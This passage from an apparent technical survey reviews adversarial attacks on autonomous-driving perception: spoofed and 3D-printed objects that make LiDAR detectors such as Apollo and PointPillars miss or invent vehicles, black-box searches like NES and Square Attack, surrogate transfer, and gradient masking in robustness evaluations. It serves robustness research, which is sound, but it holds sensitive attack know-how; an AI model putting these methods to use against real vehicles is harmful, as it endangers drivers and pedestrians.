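The optimised version couldn't place each point freely, because the laser equipment limited what was possible. It varied only three numbers, which rotated the whole group of false points around the sensor, moved it nearer or farther away, and stretched its height. For each grid cell $j$, Apollo's network outputs an "objectness" value $o_j$, the probability that the cell belongs to an obstacle, and a "positiveness" value $q_j$, its confidence in the detection. With a weight $g_j$ that is highest at the spot where the false vehicle should appear, the search minimised

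$$\sum_j\big(1-q_j\,o_j\big)\,g_j$$

The loss multiplies objectness by positiveness because Apollo applies a threshold to each. An objectness of 0.9 is of little use if positiveness is 0.1, and the product is then only 0.09.

Gradient steps alone often failed. Cao and colleagues plotted the loss against rotation and distance and found it noisy over short distances and nearly flat over long ones. Small steps got stuck in poor local minima, while large steps followed noise in the slope. Cao and colleagues then started the gradient search from a grid of rotations and distances. Across 300 recorded scans, the average success rate for 20, 40 and 60 false points rose from 18.9% to 43.3%, and with 60 points it reached about 75%. (The paper's introduction gives the improvement as 30% to 75%.) They don't report a success rate for the grid without gradient steps, so the gradient's contribution is unclear.

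A weakness in Apollo's preprocessing explains how so few false points could be detected as a vehicle. Apollo sorts points into cells on the ground, which discards much of the height information, so it grouped reflections from the road with the false points. In one case, 20 false points became an obstacle of 283 points. Apollo classified every successful false obstacle as a vehicle, although the search didn't target any particular label.

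The false points also worked on scans they had not been optimised for. When Cao and colleagues added a successful set of 60 points to the next 15 scans, about 1.5 seconds of driving, it succeeded more than 75% of the time on average. However, they added all the points in software to scans from real roads. They had measured what the laser could do on a stationary 16-beam sensor, while the road scans came from a 64-beam one. They acknowledge that they did not show that a laser could be aimed precisely at the sensor of a moving car.

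### Objects that a detector misses

In *LiDAR-Adv*, also from 2019, Cao and colleagues changed the shape of an object on the road so that Apollo would overlook it. To insert the object into a real scan, they computed where the sensor's beams would hit its surface and deleted the background points behind it. Their search lowered the detector's confidence where the object was. To keep the surface smooth, they added a penalty that discouraged neighbouring corner points from moving in different directions and a second that limited how far each point moved.

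The search had a white-box version, which used the gradient of the smoothed model, and a black-box version, which used an evolutionary search. In each round, the evolutionary search created 500 variants of the object by adding random noise to the corner points, ran the detector on each, and kept the best five for the next round. The white-box version succeeded somewhat more often, and its objects were visibly smoother, which makes them easier to manufacture.

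Cao and colleagues also searched for shapes that Apollo would detect but give a chosen wrong label. They succeeded in 75% of cases overall. The rate ranged from 50% when the search started from a cylinder to 100% when it started from a sphere.

The researchers optimised most of these objects for a single position. For a physical test, they optimised one object over several positions and orientations at once, 3D-printed it, and drove a car with a 64-beam sensor past it. Apollo did not detect the object in any of the 36 scans near the target position. It detected an ordinary box in only 12 of 18 scans. The test shows that the effect can persist with a printed object and a real sensor, but it covered only one object and a short drive.

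### A load on the roof

The objects from *LiDAR-Adv* hid only themselves. Tu and colleagues designed an object that hides the car carrying it, and they intended a single shape to work on any car in any scene. They used KITTI, a public collection of street scans from a 64-beam sensor, and tested on 6,544 cars.

The search started from a ball with 162 corner points, the same number that Cheng and colleagues used later for their own roof object. It could extend up to 0.7 m from its centre horizontally and 0.5 m vertically. For each car, software estimated the position of the roof, placed the object there and simulated the scan. As with image detectors, the loss has to cover every candidate box $n$ that overlaps the car:

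$$\sum_n -\mathrm{IoU}_n\,\log(1-s_n)$$

Here $s_n$ is the candidate's confidence, and $\mathrm{IoU}_n$ (intersection over union) is the area the candidate shares with the car's true box, divided by the total area the two cover. A candidate with an IoU of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.9 adds 1.84 to the loss. If its confidence falls to 0.2, it adds only 0.18. Only candidates whose confidence and IoU both exceed 0.1 count toward the loss, and a further term keeps the surface smooth.

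Tu and colleagues could compute gradients for a version of PIXOR that uses a smooth measure of point density in each cell. A gradient search and a genetic algorithm performed almost equally well on this detector. The genetic algorithm kept 16 candidate shapes, mixed the features of good ones and added random changes. They used only the genetic algorithm to compare all four detectors, because some contained steps that blocked the gradient.

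| Detector attacked | Success with object made for PIXOR | Success with object made for PIXOR (density) | Success with object made for PointRCNN | Success with object made for PointPillars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIXOR | 77.3% | 66.4% | 33.3% | 54.9% |
| PIXOR (density) | 66.0% | 80.9% | 33.7% | 38.4% |
| PointRCNN | 20.1% | 20.0% | 32.3% | 28.4% |
| PointPillars | 8.2% | 7.7% | 20.5% | 57.5% |

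The object made for PointPillars transferred fairly well to PIXOR, but the objects made for PIXOR hardly worked on PointPillars. Two detectors are therefore not always equally useful as surrogates for each other. PointRCNN was the hardest to attack. It produces a candidate box from each point, so an attack on a nearby car, which has many points, must suppress many boxes. The success rate was almost zero close to the sensor and rose with distance, which fits this explanation.

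These rates don't all mean that the car vanished from the output. Tu and colleagues counted a car as detected only if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes, seen from above, exceeded 0.7. For a box of the correct size that is shifted sideways by a distance $d$ from a car of width $w$, the overlap is

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{w-d}{w+d}$$

For a car 1.8 m wide, the overlap drops below 0.7 once the predicted box is shifted sideways by more than 32 cm. A detector that places the car a third of a metre too far to the left therefore counts as having missed it. Tu and colleagues recognised that the rate depends on this threshold and also plotted the share of cars detected at other thresholds.

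Ordinary loads also caused failures. An unaltered couch on the roof hid the car from PIXOR in 23.3% of cases, and a canoe did so in 26.9%. After the search moved each corner point of these objects by at most 3 cm, the rates rose to 68.6% and 59.5%. A chair was much less effective, hiding the car in 14.1% of cases before the search and 23.3% after.

### Newer detectors and a black-box attack

A later method, *LiDAttack* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024), needs only the detector's outputs and a much smaller object. It searches for a few points to add within 20 cm of a target. A genetic algorithm combines and mutates sets of point positions, and simulated annealing then refines the result, sometimes accepting a worse candidate so that the search can leave a local optimum. The score that guides the search depends on the detector's confidence, the added points' distance from the target, and their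 distances from one another.

Chen and colleagues report attack success rates of up to 90% on PointRCNN, PointPillars and PV-RCNN++. The added object had less than 0.1% of the target's volume, which is less than about 12 litres for a car 4.5 m long, 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high. In their tests, the attack also worked with printed objects, both indoors and outdoors.

*Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues, July 2026) compared five attacks on four detectors and found a very different result for LiDAttack. It tested two older detectors, PointPillars, which uses pillars, and CenterPoint, which uses voxels, and two newer ones, PillarNeSt (pillars) and FocalFormer3D (voxels). Four of the attacks were white-box. Three of these move, remove or add points to lower the detector's confidence, and the fourth weakens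 the internal features that contribute most to detection and strengthens the others. LiDAttack was the only black-box attack.

The table shows what percentage of its average precision for cars each detector lost on nuScenes, a public driving dataset recorded with a 32-beam sensor. A negative number means precision improved.

| Attack | CenterPoint | FocalFormer3D | PillarNeSt | PointPillars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
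| Moving points | 65.5 | 38.9 | 20.2 | 10.0 |
| Removing points | 15.1 | 20.6 | 24.6 | 25.9 |
| Adding points | 3.9 | 7.8 | 32.2 | 85.4 |
| Altering internal features | 16.6 | 17.5 | 8.0 | 8.6 |
| LiDAttack (black-box) | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Chandorkar and colleagues conclude from the last row that the detectors are robust to black-box attacks. One black-box method is too few to support such a general claim, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of access. The white-box attack that moves points cut CenterPoint's precision by 65.5%, but LiDAttack was not allowed to move existing points. The white-box attack that adds points is a closer comparison, and it cut CenterPoint's precision by only 3.9%. Most of the gap on this detector therefore comes from the kind of change each attack could make. On PointPillars, the white-box attack that adds points cut precision by 85.4%, while LiDAttack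 didn't reduce it at all. Gradients could explain that gap, but so could a larger number of added points.

Neither older nor newer designs were clearly more robust. FocalFormer3D was less affected than CenterPoint by moved points, but more affected by the other three white-box attacks. PillarNeSt withstood added points much better than PointPillars, but was twice as sensitive to moved points. For pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, moving points reduced precision by 85.8% on CenterPoint and 81.5% on FocalFormer3D. Chandorkar and colleagues suggest that the voxel-based detectors memorise typical arrangements of points from their training data. Their experiments are consistent with this explanation but don't test it directly.

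When an attack moved points, objects within 20 m of the sensor were about as vulnerable as those 35 to 50 m away, even though nearby objects have far more points. In contrast, Tu and colleagues found that a rooftop object almost never hid a nearby car from PointRCNN. A rooftop object leaves the points on the car's body in place, whereas an attack that moves points can distort the whole car.

The 65.5% figure is a relative loss of precision, not a success rate. The study also reports success rates, using its own definition. It excludes objects that the detector missed on the unaltered scan, but it counts an attack as successful if the detector gives the correct label with a confidence below 0.15. Many other studies would count that as a failed attack.

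The two changes can cancel each other out. Suppose a detector finds 90 of 100 cars, and an attack makes it lose 45 of them and leaves another 5 correctly labeled but with confidence below 0.15. Counting every missed car gives a failure rate of 55%, while the new definition gives 50 out of 90, or 56%. In the study, the new and usual success rates differed by at most two percentage points on the Waymo dataset. Averaged over the four detectors, the success rate was 70.2% for moved points and between 48% and 50% for the other white-box attacks.

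### What LiDAR-SHIELD found

Gkillas and colleagues published a test system in which a detector runs in its own software environment and, on request, returns a description of the model, its output for a given scan, or the input gradient. The same attack code can therefore test different detectors without installing them.

Three attacks were tested on KITTI against PointPillars and SECOND, a voxel-based detector. The first moved existing points using 40 steps of PGD, with a limit on how far each point could travel. The second used the saliency ranking to remove points over ten rounds. The third added 300 points in salient regions and used the gradient to adjust their positions. The table shows how much of its original mean average precision each detector kept.

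| Attack | SECOND | PointPillars |
|---|---|---|
| Moving points by up to 5 cm | 90.91% | 33.02% |
| Moving points by up to 10 cm | 65.48% | 10.59% |
| Removing 0.5% of points | 83.15% | 80.25% |
| Removing 1.5% of points | 67.98% | 57.40% |
| Adding 300 points, moved by up to 0.3 m | 71.73% | 87.85% |
| Adding 300 points, moved by up to 0.5 m | 65.28% | 75.83% |
| Adding 300 points, moved by up to 0.7 m | 71.12% | 76.76% |

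On simulated scans from CARLA, moving points by up to 10 cm left PointPillars with 3.46% of its original precision. The study doesn't compare these searches with random displacements or deletions of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the loss comes from the search rather than the disturbance alone.

These results contradict the July analysis by Chandorkar and colleagues, which found voxel-based detectors more sensitive to moved points and pillar-based ones more sensitive to added points. In *LiDAR-SHIELD*, the pillar-based detector was far more sensitive to moved points, and the voxel-based one was more sensitive to added points. The studies used different voxel-based detectors, datasets and attacks, but both tested PointPillars. It lost 10.0% of its precision for cars under one study's attack that moved points and 89% of its overall precision under the other's. Given these conflicting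 results, neither pillars nor voxels can be called more robust in general.

The two studies' findings on LiDAttack also differ. A version in *LiDAR-SHIELD* added 20 points within half a metre of each target and could run the detector up to 1,000 times per target. It lowered SECOND's mean average precision from 70.43 to 52.51, a loss of about 25%. The white-box attack that added 300 points reduced the same detector's precision by between 28% and 35%. Black-box attacks can therefore substantially reduce the performance of LiDAR detectors, contrary to the conclusion of the July analysis.

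### Is PGD a poor fit for LiDAR?

Chandorkar and colleagues argue that standard methods such as FGSM and PGD are poorly suited to LiDAR because they don't account for the sensor's physics or the non-differentiable preprocessing, and because they often produce noise that the detector's encoding of the points filters out. Their five attacks did not include PGD, so their experiments don't test the claim.

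The results from *LiDAR-SHIELD* contradict the claim that the encoding filters out small point movements. PGD cut PointPillars' precision on KITTI by two thirds while moving points by no more than 5 cm. SECOND lost only 9% at the same limit, so the encoding may protect some detectors, but it doesn't protect all of them.

Preprocessing obstructs every search that needs a gradient through it, and the repairs used on Apollo also apply to PGD. The objection about sensor physics concerns the perturbation set. PGD can move points off their beams if the tester allows it, but so can the point-moving attack that Chandorkar and colleagues chose instead. If the search changes an object's corner points and simulates a new scan at each step, the scanned points stay on their beams whatever the optimiser. Tu and colleagues and *LiDAR-Adv* both did this with Adam, a gradient method with momentum. Tu and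 colleagues avoided PGD's clipping because it conflicts with momentum, a problem Carlini and Wagner had described for images.

The results in *LiDAR-SHIELD* call for caution because its gradient searches missed stronger attacks. When the added points could move by up to 0.7 m instead of 0.5 m, SECOND kept more of its precision, 71.12% instead of 65.28%. The larger limit allows every arrangement that the smaller one does, so a search that found the most damaging arrangement could not have done less damage with the larger limit. Gkillas and colleagues suggest that the larger limit let points drift away from the most influential regions.

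The same weakness appeared in tests of LENet, a network that assigns a label to every part of a scan. Its input is an image of distances, so PGD can change it much as it would pixels. With a limit of 0.3 on the change to each input value, 40 steps of PGD reduced LENet's accuracy score from 64.7 to 38.3. Each step was only one fortieth of the limit, so a value could reach the limit only if its gradient never changed sign. Square Attack, a random search that changes square regions and uses only the network's outputs, reduced the score to 19.5 under the same limit.

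## Whether the search needs gradients

Square Attack did more damage to LENet than PGD did, and it never used a gradient. Most of the other searches described so far did use one. The case for doing so rests on four premises:

1. The input has very many dimensions, from 3,072 for a small sign image to about 2.76 million for a camera frame.
2. Failures near a normal input are too rare to find by random sampling. In the linear example, random noise had a chance below $10^{-196}$ of crossing the margin.
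3. Without a gradient, the search has to work out a useful direction from the model's outputs, and the number of queries (runs of the model on a chosen input) grows with the dimension.
4. Backpropagation gives the direction for about the cost of one more pass through the model.

Without access to gradients, a search can estimate them by changing one input value at a time. For a sign image, each estimate takes 3,073 queries, one for the current image and one for each of its 3,072 values. Forty steps of PGD therefore take 122,920 queries, compared with 40 gradient calls when gradients are available. For a camera frame, 40 steps take about 111 million queries.

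These numbers support the claim that the search takes less computation with gradients, but not that it requires them. A developer whose computer runs the sign classifier 1,000 times a second could finish the 122,920 queries in about two minutes. At the same speed, the search on the camera frame would take 31 hours. The numbers also depend on the premises that the search estimates every entry of the gradient at every step and may change every pixel independently, and several methods do neither.

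### Estimating the gradient from random directions

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, kept PGD but replaced the exact gradient with a rough estimate. Their search draws a random direction $u$, moves the image a tiny distance $\sigma$ along it and the same distance the opposite way, and queries the model at both points. If the probability of the target label $t$ is higher at the first point, $u$ is a helpful direction, and the size of the difference shows how helpful. The estimate is an average over $n$ directions, each weighted by its difference:

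$$\hat g=\frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[P(t\mid x+\sigma u_i)-P(t\mid x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i$$

The search then takes a PGD step along the sign of $\hat g$. This gradient estimator is a form of natural evolution strategies (NES).

Ilyas and colleagues estimated each gradient from 50 points, in 25 pairs, on images with 268,203 values. Such an estimate captures only about 25/268,203 of the gradient's squared length, so it points more than 89 degrees away from the true gradient. The estimate is still better than a random guess, and the small gains add up over many steps.

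Tests of the method used Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, with changes of up to 0.05 per pixel value and a randomly chosen target label for each image. Other tests covered versions of the method for models that return less information.

| What the model reveals | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
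| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

The search used a median of 11,550 queries, about 2% of the 536,406 it would need to estimate a single gradient on these images by testing each pixel value in both directions. At 50 queries per estimate, 11,550 queries are enough for about 230 steps.

If the model returns only its top label, the search cannot measure the target's probability on the original image, where the target is not the top label. The search therefore starts from a photograph of the target class. It alternates between moving this image closer to the original and raising the target's probability, while always keeping the target in the visible results. Ilyas and colleagues used this version on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returned a list of labels with scores of unknown meaning. The service labelled their altered photograph of skiers "dog" with a score of 91%.

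Queries to a commercial service also cost money. Another company, Clarifai, charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 predictions after the first 2,500. At that price, the median attack using all probabilities would have cost about $22, and the median attack using only the top label about $6,500.

### Random search with squares

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, gave up estimating the gradient altogether. When the limit applies to each pixel value separately, their search works as follows:

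1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, every colour value goes up or down by the full limit $\delta$, at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour, choose at random whether the whole square goes to the upper or the lower limit.
3. Query the model, and keep the square only if the margin between the correct label and the best wrong one has shrunk.
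4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the model fails or the queries run out.

Each of the first squares covers 5% of the image, or 50 by 50 pixels on a picture 224 pixels wide. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared the method with earlier ones on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with a limit of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per image. The table gives the average number of queries in successful attacks.

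| Search | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits (improved gradient estimation) | 957 | 727 | 394 |
| SignHunter (estimates only the gradient's signs) | 471 | 129 | 95 |
| Square Attack | 197 | 73 | 31 |

Square Attack failed on 0.3% of images for Inception v3 and on none for the other two models. These attacks were untargeted, so the 197 queries on Inception v3 are not comparable with the 11,550 that Ilyas and colleagues needed to produce a particular wrong label.

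The median number of queries on VGG-16 was one, so the random stripes alone made the model fail on at least half of the photographs. This contradicts the second premise as stated. Failures are extremely rare among images with independent noise on every pixel, but they are common with some other random patterns of the same strength.

Andriushchenko and colleagues measured how much the pattern matters by changing one design choice at a time on ResNet-50. When each update altered scattered pixels with independent signs, the search needed 401 queries on average. Grouping the same number of pixels into a square reduced this to 153, and giving each colour in the square a single sign reduced it to 73. They attribute this to the convolutional filters at the start of these networks, which are small square grids of weights that slide across the image. A square update completely covers the filter at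 more positions than any other shape of the same area. The search therefore uses a rough guide to which directions matter, based on the type of network and not on its weights.

Even scattered updates needed only 401 queries, far fewer than the number of pixels. Unlike random sampling, random search keeps every change that helps, so it doesn't have to find a complete failure in one draw.

Adversarially trained models are harder to attack without gradients. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, 50 runs of Square Attack with 20,000 queries each reduced accuracy to 88.25%, close to the 88.13% of the best white-box search, but used a million queries on every image that remained correctly classified. PGD reduced accuracy to 89.3% with 2,000 gradient calls, taking 100 steps from each of 20 random starts.

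Using the gradient hindered the search under a different perturbation set, which limited the Euclidean size of the change to 2.0. Networks trained in the same way kept 59.8% accuracy under PGD with 100 random starts but only 16.7% under the gradient-free Square Attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute this to a masked gradient, which is zero, noisy or misleading even though failure inputs exist.

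*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) combines NES with a search for the best place to put a patch. The patch starts small and grows only when progress stalls. An attack counted as a success if it lowered the confidence of the image's top label by at least 0.25, to 0.10 or less. The search succeeded on 77.5% of images with YOLOv5, 89.7% with Faster R-CNN and 59.1% with YOLOS, a transformer-based detector.

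The query counts in this study are less reliable. For YOLOv5, the paper gives a median of 1,079 in one place and 49 in another. It also lists a confidence drop of 0.075 for Faster R-CNN, which doesn't fit a success rate of almost 90% when each success required a drop of 0.25. On YOLOv5, a fixed patch covering 14.8% of the image needed 133 queries, about an eighth of the 1,079 listed for the growing patch, whose median size was 8.3%. A searcher with few queries can thus compensate by making a larger, more visible change.

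### Searches that see only the label

Because most small changes leave the label unchanged, Ilyas and colleagues built a substitute for the missing score. They added small random noise to the image 50 times and measured how often the target label ranked first. An image well inside the target's region keeps the label more often than one near the edge. Each score takes 50 queries instead of one, which accounts for most of the increase from 49,624 queries to 2.7 million.

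Other methods start from an image that the model already gets wrong and bring it closer to the original image. The Boundary Attack (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2018) does this with a random walk along the boundary between the two labels. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) attributes the method's extremely low efficiency to the walk being unguided. Later methods such as HopSkipJump estimate the slope of the boundary from random trials, which still takes many queries.

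Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, worked on a method that turns labels into a number the search can minimise. For any direction $v$ away from the original image $x$, it looks for the distance at which the model first fails:

$$r(v)=\inf\Big\{\lambda>0 : \text{the model fails on } x+\lambda\,\tfrac{v}{\|v\|}\Big\}$$

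A binary search finds the distance to the boundary along a given direction by repeatedly halving the interval, so ten queries locate it to within about a thousandth of the starting range. The search can then test whether a slightly different direction is better with one query, by moving the same distance along the new direction and checking the label. If the model still fails there, the boundary is at least as close in that direction.

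Xu and colleagues also worked out how good a gradient estimate from such yes-or-no answers can be. With $q$ random directions at right angles to one another in $d$ dimensions, the expected squared cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is

$$\frac{1}{d}\Big(\frac{2}{\pi}(q-1)+1\Big)$$

A squared cosine of 1 would mean a perfect estimate. With 200 directions and 3,072 values, the squared cosine is 0.042, which is a cosine of about 0.2. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 150,528 values, and the same 200 directions give a cosine of only 0.03. Matching the first estimate on this larger image would take about 9,800 directions. The third premise therefore holds for directions drawn without knowledge of the model. It fails only if the search chooses better directions, as Square Attack does.

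On small images, label-only search can take fairly few queries. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019) used CMA, the evolutionary algorithm that Venkatesh and colleagues later combined with PGD, on three datasets, including the German traffic signs. The search needed at most 200 rounds of at most 20 candidates each, or 4,000 queries. In one version, people chose which candidates looked most like the original, and about ten such choices were enough to find a misclassified image. Using human judgment removes the need for a numerical limit such as $\delta$, but it is practical only because the search takes so few rounds.

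### Moving the gradient to another model

A searcher who cannot differentiate the target can compute the gradient on a surrogate model and hope that the failure transfers to the target. The surrogate may be a public model for the same task, or one that the searcher trains on inputs labelled by the target, which requires queries to the target but not its gradient. Researchers usually call such an attack black-box, although the search still depends on the surrogate's gradient. *Dynamic Deception* (2026), for example, searches for a "black-box" patch that makes a detector report a stop sign, and backpropagates through a surrogate detector at every step.

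Transfer has several possible causes. Two models trained for the same task may have similar gradients, and these don't need to match closely. In the linear example, a surrogate with the right sign for 77% of the weights would have been enough. Two models may also share components. *Beyond Crash* (2026) tested patches on two versions of a driving model. Both used a ResNet-34 network to process images, but they differed in the parts that choose the car's actions. A patch made using one version scored 100% on the other by one of the study's two success measures. By the second measure, it did about as well as when the attacker had the target's weights. The test was meant to imitate a software update, so it provides little evidence about transfer between unrelated systems.

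Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, tried to make transfer more reliable by optimising one patch on two detectors at once. During training, the search adjusts the weight of each detector's loss so that neither dominates, and blanks out random parts of the patch so that its effect doesn't depend on a few pixels. The table shows each detector's mean average precision on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, with the patch pasted onto the objects.

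| Patch optimised on | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain grey patch) | 58.89 | 46.95 | 56.89 |
| YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN | 23.61 | 29.27 | 32.08 (unseen) |
| YOLOv5 and SSD | 33.09 | 33.87 (unseen) | 21.00 |
| Faster R-CNN and SSD | 28.15 (unseen) | 28.30 | 29.03 |

Every patch lowered the precision of the detector left out of the search, by 13 to 31 points compared with the grey patch. An older method that used YOLOv5 alone reduced SSD's precision to 37.47, so the second surrogate probably helped, although the two methods also differ in other ways. YOLOv5's precision was higher with a patch optimised partly on YOLOv5 (33.09) than with one optimised only on other detectors (28.15), so including the target among the surrogates does not guarantee a stronger attack. Zhu and colleagues also report success in CARLA and with printed patches but give no figures for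 either.

Transfer tends to fail when the surrogate performs a different task from the target, as when signs optimised on a classifier failed to fool detectors. It also tends to fail when the two models represent the input differently, as with the rooftop objects made for PIXOR and tested on PointPillars. Attacks that aim for a particular wrong label are harder to transfer than those that aim for any error. Ilyas and colleagues cite an earlier attack on Clarifai's image classifier that used several surrogates and no queries to the target. Only 18% of its targeted examples transferred.

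A searcher with some access to the target can combine a surrogate with queries. In their work on LiDAR, Cheng and colleagues kept a surrogate's step only if it lowered the target's loss. Xu and colleagues added the surrogate's gradient to the random directions that their search tests. On the image with 150,528 values, a surrogate gradient with a cosine of 0.2 to the true one would be as useful as the 9,800 random directions. If the surrogate is a poor match, its direction does little when tested on the target, and the search relies on the random ones.

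### A few meaningful parameters

A search has less need for gradients when it varies only a few properties of a scene and failures are common. *Strike (with) a Pose*, by Alcorn, Li and colleagues, used detailed 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, such as a school bus and a fire truck, and varied only their position and rotation, six numbers in all. Inception v3 was right 83% of the time on ordinary views of the objects, but for the median object it was right in only 3.09% of random poses. Random sampling therefore finds a failure almost at once.

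Some of these failures are less interesting than others, because the poses included buses lying on their roofs and objects so close to the camera that they filled the picture. Alcorn and colleagues themselves call naming an object in an arbitrary pose an ill-posed task. However, they also started from poses that the model classified correctly and changed one number at a time. Typically, a tilt of about 8 degrees was enough to cause an error.

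It was harder to produce a particular wrong label, and here a gradient helped. Alcorn and colleagues compared three searches, each of which started from the best of 300 random poses:

| Search | Median share of attempts that hit the target label |
|---|---|
| Random search | 78% |
| Gradient estimated by changing one parameter at a time | 92% |
| Gradient from a differentiable renderer | 32% |

Estimating the gradient takes only 18 queries per step, because there are just nine numbers to vary, each in both directions (each of the three rotation angles counts as two numbers). The result for the differentiable renderer is not directly comparable, because that renderer produces cruder images. Its gradients were also surprisingly noisy, and it ran several orders of magnitude slower than the ordinary renderer. This undermines the fourth premise for scene parameters, because although backpropagation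 through the perception model is fast, the gradient also has to pass through the renderer, which can take longer than hundreds of ordinary queries.

Most of the failures that Alcorn and colleagues found in Inception v3 transferred to other models. Of the poses that Inception v3 had confidently misclassified, AlexNet got 99.9% wrong, ResNet-50 99.4% and the detector YOLOv3 75.5%. But AlexNet also misclassified 99.67% of random poses. The transfer therefore reflects a weakness that the models share across most poses, and the search did little to find it. Alcorn and colleagues offer two explanations, one of which is that training data lack unusual poses because photographers rarely take pictures of objects in them. Even when the other models also failed, they often gave a different wrong label. AlexNet gave the same one as Inception v3 in 10.1% of its errors, and ResNet-50 did so in 27.7%.

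In *SADA*, Hamdi, Müller and Ghanem (2020) trained an adversary to produce many failures of this kind. To attack the detector YOLOv3, they varied eight parameters of a rendered street scene, including the camera's distance and direction and the direction of the light. They rendered 20,000 random scenes for each of 12 object classes, kept the 100 in which the detector was least confident of the correct label, and trained a generative adversarial network to produce similar parameters. Training used gradients from the adversary's own two networks but none from the detector or the renderer. In a second experiment, the adversary attacked a driving model in CARLA by varying the weather and the height and tilt of the car's camera.

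The table shows how often the parameters each method proposed led to a failure. A failure was a confidence of 0.3 or less for the detector, and a success rate of 60% or less over five routes for the car.

| Method | Detector (8 parameters) | Driving straight (3) | One turn (3) | Full route (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 45.7% | 8% | 18% | 48% |
| Regression on the scores | 45.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
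| Bayesian optimisation | 56.1% | – | – | – |
| Generative adversary | 80.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A simple regression that predicts the score from the parameters did as well as the trained adversary with three parameters, but no better than random sampling with eight. Random sampling finds a failure of the detector in about two renders, so neither method is needed to find just one. The adversary is useful for finding many failures, and Hamdi and colleagues used it to show that YOLOv3 has particular trouble with objects seen from above and in front or behind. The driving data took far longer to collect, since the 1,000 random trials lasted 15 minutes each, for a total of 250 hours of computing.

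### Required, or only cheaper

Each substitute for the target's gradient gives something up.

| Substitute | What the searcher needs | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimates from random directions | Scores and often thousands of queries | Accuracy in each step |
| Square Attack | Scores | Fine control over the change, and speed on robust models |
| Label-only search | Labels | Up to millions of queries for a targeted failure |
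| Surrogate model | A readable model for a similar task | Any assurance that the target will fail too |
| A few scene parameters | A renderer or simulator | All failures that the parameters cannot express |

None of them needs the target's gradient, so adversarial search does not require one. Whether gradients make the search more efficient depends on the perturbation set. They help most when the search may change every pixel and has to produce a particular label or defeat a robust model. With a handful of parameters, they help little, and a slow renderer or a masked gradient can make them counterproductive. Between these extremes, the advantage tends to grow with the number of variables, as it did when Yang and colleagues went from one painted rectangle to five. The attacks on LiDAR detectors fit this pattern only loosely. LiDAttack needs only the detector's outputs, and a genetic algorithm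 matched the gradient search on PIXOR, although the rooftop object had 162 movable corner points.

The amount of computation per search matters most in adversarial training, which runs a new search each time a training image comes up. Mądry and colleagues used seven gradient steps per search on CIFAR-10. Estimating each gradient one input value at a time would have taken 21,511 queries per search. Square Attack would need far fewer queries at the start, but it stops early only when it finds a failure, and failures become harder to find as the model improves. Training a model on the failures of a pixel-level search is therefore hardly practical without gradients, although a developer can test a finished model without them.

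## What it shows when the search finds nothing

When an adversarial search finds a failure input, anyone can confirm the failure by running the model on that input. When the search finds nothing, the attack success rate is zero, and there are three possible explanations. The model may be robust, meaning that no input in the perturbation set makes it fail. Its gradient may be masked, meaning that it is zero or noisy, so the search misses failures that exist. Or the search may have been too weak, for example because it took too few steps.

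A search that finds no failures can still be better evidence of reliability than random testing. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, while a search directed towards failures might find one. If a strong search finds nothing, random disturbances within the same limits are unlikely to cause a failure either, but it is hard to know whether a search was strong.

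### A classifier that rounds its input

Masking is easy to produce in the linear stop sign classifier, which has 3,072 inputs and weights of $+0.01$ or $-0.01$. Suppose its designers add a step that rounds every input value to the nearest tenth. The rounded image still scores 0.5, and the search can still change each value by up to 0.03.

Because rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, PGD never moves the input from its starting point, however many steps it takes. A random start pushes about 15% of the values across a rounding border, but without regard to their weights, so the score changes by only about 0.02 and PGD still finds no failure.

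Failures exist all the same. A value of 0.43 can rise to 0.46, which rounds to 0.5 instead of 0.4. If the values are spread evenly, about 30% of them lie close enough to a border to cross it in the direction that lowers the score. Each of these changes by a full tenth after rounding, so the score can fall by about

$$0.30\times3072\times0.1\times0.01\approx0.92$$

The score drops as much with rounding as without it, because rounding blocks 70% of the changes but makes the rest more than three times larger. BPDA, which treats the slope of rounding as 1 on the backward pass, finds the failure because it recovers the sign of every weight. A black-box search can also find it by moving one value at a time by 0.03 and keeping each change that lowers the score, which takes at most 6,144 queries.

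The cross-entropy gradient also vanishes when a model is extremely confident. Croce and Hein (2020) point out in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that multiplying all logits by the same positive number can make a model this confident without changing its labels. If there are two labels and the correct one's logit is higher by 5, the wrong one has a probability of 0.7%. Multiplying the logits by 100 increases the difference to 500 and reduces that probability to about $10^{-217}$, which is stored as zero in single precision. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model whose gradient was zero in nearly every entry. Dividing its logits by a constant was enough to make PGD effective again.

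### Nine defences from one conference

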